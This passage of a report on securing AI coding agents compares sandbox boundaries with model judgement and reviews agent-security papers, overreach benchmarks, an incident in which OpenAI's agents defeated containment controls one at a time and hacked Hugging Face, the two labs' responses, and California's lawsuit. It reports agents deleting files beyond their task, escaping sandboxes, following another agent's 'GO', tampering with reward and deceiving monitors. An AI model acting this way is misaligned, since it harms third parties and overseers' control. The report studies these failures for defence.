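| Read the code, without network access | Changing the code or sending it elsewhere | Whether the agent's advice is sound |
| Propose changes | Changing the website without approval | Whether the proposal is safe, with a reviewer as a second check |
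| Merge changes | Changing other projects | Whether each change to the website is safe |
| Merge changes and manage the servers and database | Reaching other companies' systems | Almost everything that happens to the shop's data and service |

Anthropic separates the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while wider access has increased the possible damage. If new access makes the worst failure ten times as damaging, that failure has to become ten times rarer for the expected damage to stay the same. If the agent needs that access for its work, a tighter boundary can't make the failure rarer, so the improvement has to come from the model or whoever checks its work. Anthropic cites its decision not to release Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a case where the possible damage was too great.

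### Boundaries first

Anthropic puts boundaries first because defences that depend on the model work only with some probability. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) goes further and treats the model as completely untrusted. It compares the model to a computer user who might fall for a phishing email, and argues that an operating system should stay secure whatever its users do.

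The comparison also shows the argument's limits. An operating system can stop a deceived user from reading other people's files, but it can't stop that user from sending their own savings to a fraudster. Similarly, the shop's sandbox protects everything outside the project from the agent, but it doesn't prevent a bad merge within the project.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that an explicit policy lets people see why the system blocked an action and check the policy against a specification. If they then narrow the set of permitted actions, everything the policy already excluded stays excluded, provided enforcement works. Retraining a model gives no such assurance, because it may fix one fault and introduce another.

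However, the paper counts only prohibited actions as security violations, so the flawed merge wouldn't qualify. It also leaves open how to confirm that a formal policy matches people's plain-language instructions, so the uncertainty that Anthropic wants to keep out of enforcement can return when someone writes the policy.

The paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents. In all of them, information reached a place it shouldn't have, which information-flow labels are meant to prevent.

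These arguments show that an operator should use a boundary wherever one can express the required limit, but not that boundaries can express every limit. Anthropic writes that the model has to compensate where defences in the environment aren't available. Christodorescu and colleagues also recommend combining more robust models with safeguards in the system and for its users.

### Several independent controls

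OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. It wants several independent controls for each security goal, covering prevention, detection and damage limitation. It argues that a group of agents would then have to get past all the controls simultaneously. If two controls each fail 1% of the time, independently of each other, both fail only 0.01% of the time.

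The incident casts doubt on this, because an attacker that can keep its progress doesn't need every control to fail at once. OpenAI's agents defeated controls one at a time over several weeks, and later agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

Several controls can also fail for the same reason. In the merge example, the virtual machine, the network rule and the limited token all allow the request. Ten more controls of these kinds would allow it too, so they wouldn't make the harm less likely. A check on the content of the change would add protection because it has different weaknesses.

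A model that looks for missing security checks and refuses to merge unsafe code is an independent control. A second model that reviews the first one's work is another, although the two may share weaknesses, especially if the same company trained both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers got past both a model and its guard by designing a separate input for each. The need for independent controls is therefore a reason to improve the model as well as the boundary, but not every extra layer is independent.

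### Careless agents and capable ones

An operator might also argue that a light sandbox is enough because agents are mostly careless rather than hostile. A careless agent has no reason to look for flaws in the kernel, and a light sandbox starts quickly and gets in the way less. VirtusLab, a software consultancy, gives examples of harm that don't involve a malicious model, including deleted home folders and agents that start expensive cloud services without permission.

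Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured this kind of harm in about 7,500 runs with no attacker. In one task, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and a backup with the only copy of some production credentials. Claude Code, using the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files. A sandbox that restricted writing to that folder would have allowed the deletions.

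The harness made a large difference. Agents exceeded the user's request in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the harness and model, in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which let the agent continue without asking. In OpenHands, which stops to ask, they did so in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. With Sonnet 4.6 alone, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across harnesses. The choice of model also mattered, changing the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points within one harness.

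Clear instructions also helped. On matched tasks, Claude Code's overstepping rate was 17.1% when the prompt didn't spell out what the agent was allowed to do and 0.0% when it did. Qu and colleagues suspect the agent was responding to the wording of the permission rather than working out the limits for itself. If so, it may still overstep when a user leaves something out, as users usually do.

*SNARE* (2026), a later test that adapts its scenarios to provoke overreach, found overreach rates from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. OpenHands had done best in the earlier test, so its practice of asking doesn't protect users with every model and task. Neither test measures how often agents overreach in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks in which overreach was tempting.

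A light sandbox may not be enough, even if most harm comes from carelessness. The agents in OpenAI's tests attacked the boundary because it was stopping them from passing those tests. An operator therefore has to consider how capable the model is and whether it might get stuck, as well as whether it is malicious.

This leads to the opposite argument, that boundaries must be much stronger because capable models search them for gaps. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes a study that used a model to look for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands taken from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Such lists are weak boundaries because they allow anything nobody thought to forbid, but Dinaburg's test showed that a capable model can also escape virtual machines.

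*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that OpenAI's boundary failed because the package service broke established principles, including least privilege and the rule that a monitor must check every request. The incident therefore doesn't show that containment is impossible, although the paper accepts that a boundary without such gaps is hard to build and check.

Capable models need stronger boundaries, but these don't reduce what depends on the model's judgement. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a virtual machine can probably also write code with a flaw that a human reviewer would miss. Stronger isolation helps prevent the model from escaping the virtual machine, but it doesn't prevent the reviewer from merging the flawed code.

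### OpenAI's plan of action

The two companies with the most detailed public accounts of escapes have changed both their models and the boundaries around them. OpenAI published its plan on 26 August 2026, with sections on containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

The new containment rules require high-risk or untrusted code that a model writes to run in a virtual machine. After the incident, OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment where it happened and required microVMs throughout that environment. Separate network controls now apply at the sandbox and across the whole cluster of machines. High-risk work can't reach the internet, directly or through another service, except through one that provides cached web content for specific tasks. OpenAI is also using its own models to test these boundaries regularly, because later changes to a system can reopen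 closed gaps.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes changes to model training. OpenAI will reward models for recognising that a task is broken and then stopping safely or asking for help. It is also training them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources and to stay within their original permissions even if they find exposed passwords.

These goals match what went wrong. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO". Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Judgement restrained some agents, but too few to stop the attack.

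OpenAI also monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models for signs of misbehaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI paused part of its training while it made these changes, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI published the plan. The plan lists many measures but gives little evidence yet of how well they work.

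### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that its hacking tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company has moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation. A classifier now monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

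Organisations that test unreleased Claude models with reduced safeguards against hacking have to follow new rules. Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester has to verify this each time. Before the real test, the model itself tries to break out of its sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers also have to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when a task can't be solved.

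Prompts now have to tell the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access. The instruction still applies if a misconfigured network makes that claim false.

Anthropic also identifies two failures of the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in order to complete a narrow task. The company suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to both, because a task that rewards cheating can teach a model to cheat elsewhere.

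To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Another model simulated the results of every tool call, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on real systems. It suggests, however, that flaws in training environments can cause models to ignore boundaries.

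In April, before the incidents came to light, Anthropic stopped changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Improving the model's judgement therefore depends partly on ordinary engineering.

Anthropic also runs automated reviews of changes to its infrastructure code before they merge. This kind of content check would help the online shop, although such a reviewer can make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists security, safeguards against misuse and alignment as separate goals, so the company doesn't treat success at one as a substitute for the others.

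### Official guidance and agent identity

For advice beyond containment, Anthropic refers readers to a project on agent identity and authorisation at NIST, the US standards institute. It also recommends guidance on adopting agentic AI from six government agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre and including its American and British counterparts.

Agent identity concerns whether an agent should act under its own name or inherit its user's permissions. Anthropic expects a mixture of the two. If the shop's agent had its own account, the code service could let it propose changes but not merge them, even when its user could do both. Records would also show whether the agent or the user had made a change. The survey of 39 papers describes a proposal to add agent credentials to the existing standards for logging in to online services, so that a service could trace each request to the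 person who authorised it.

A separate identity makes it easier to grant fewer rights and to find out who acted, but it doesn't show whether a particular merge is safe.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments inadequately and misleading the public about safety. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

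The state sued under its unfair competition law and its public nuisance rules, which cover interference with rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua, the state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the competition law.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who says the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri points to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the incident.

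In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI developed models that don't follow instructions and that try to deceive their monitors, and that it did so without the necessary protections. The state has yet to prove these allegations, but it holds the company responsible for both the models and the safeguards around them.
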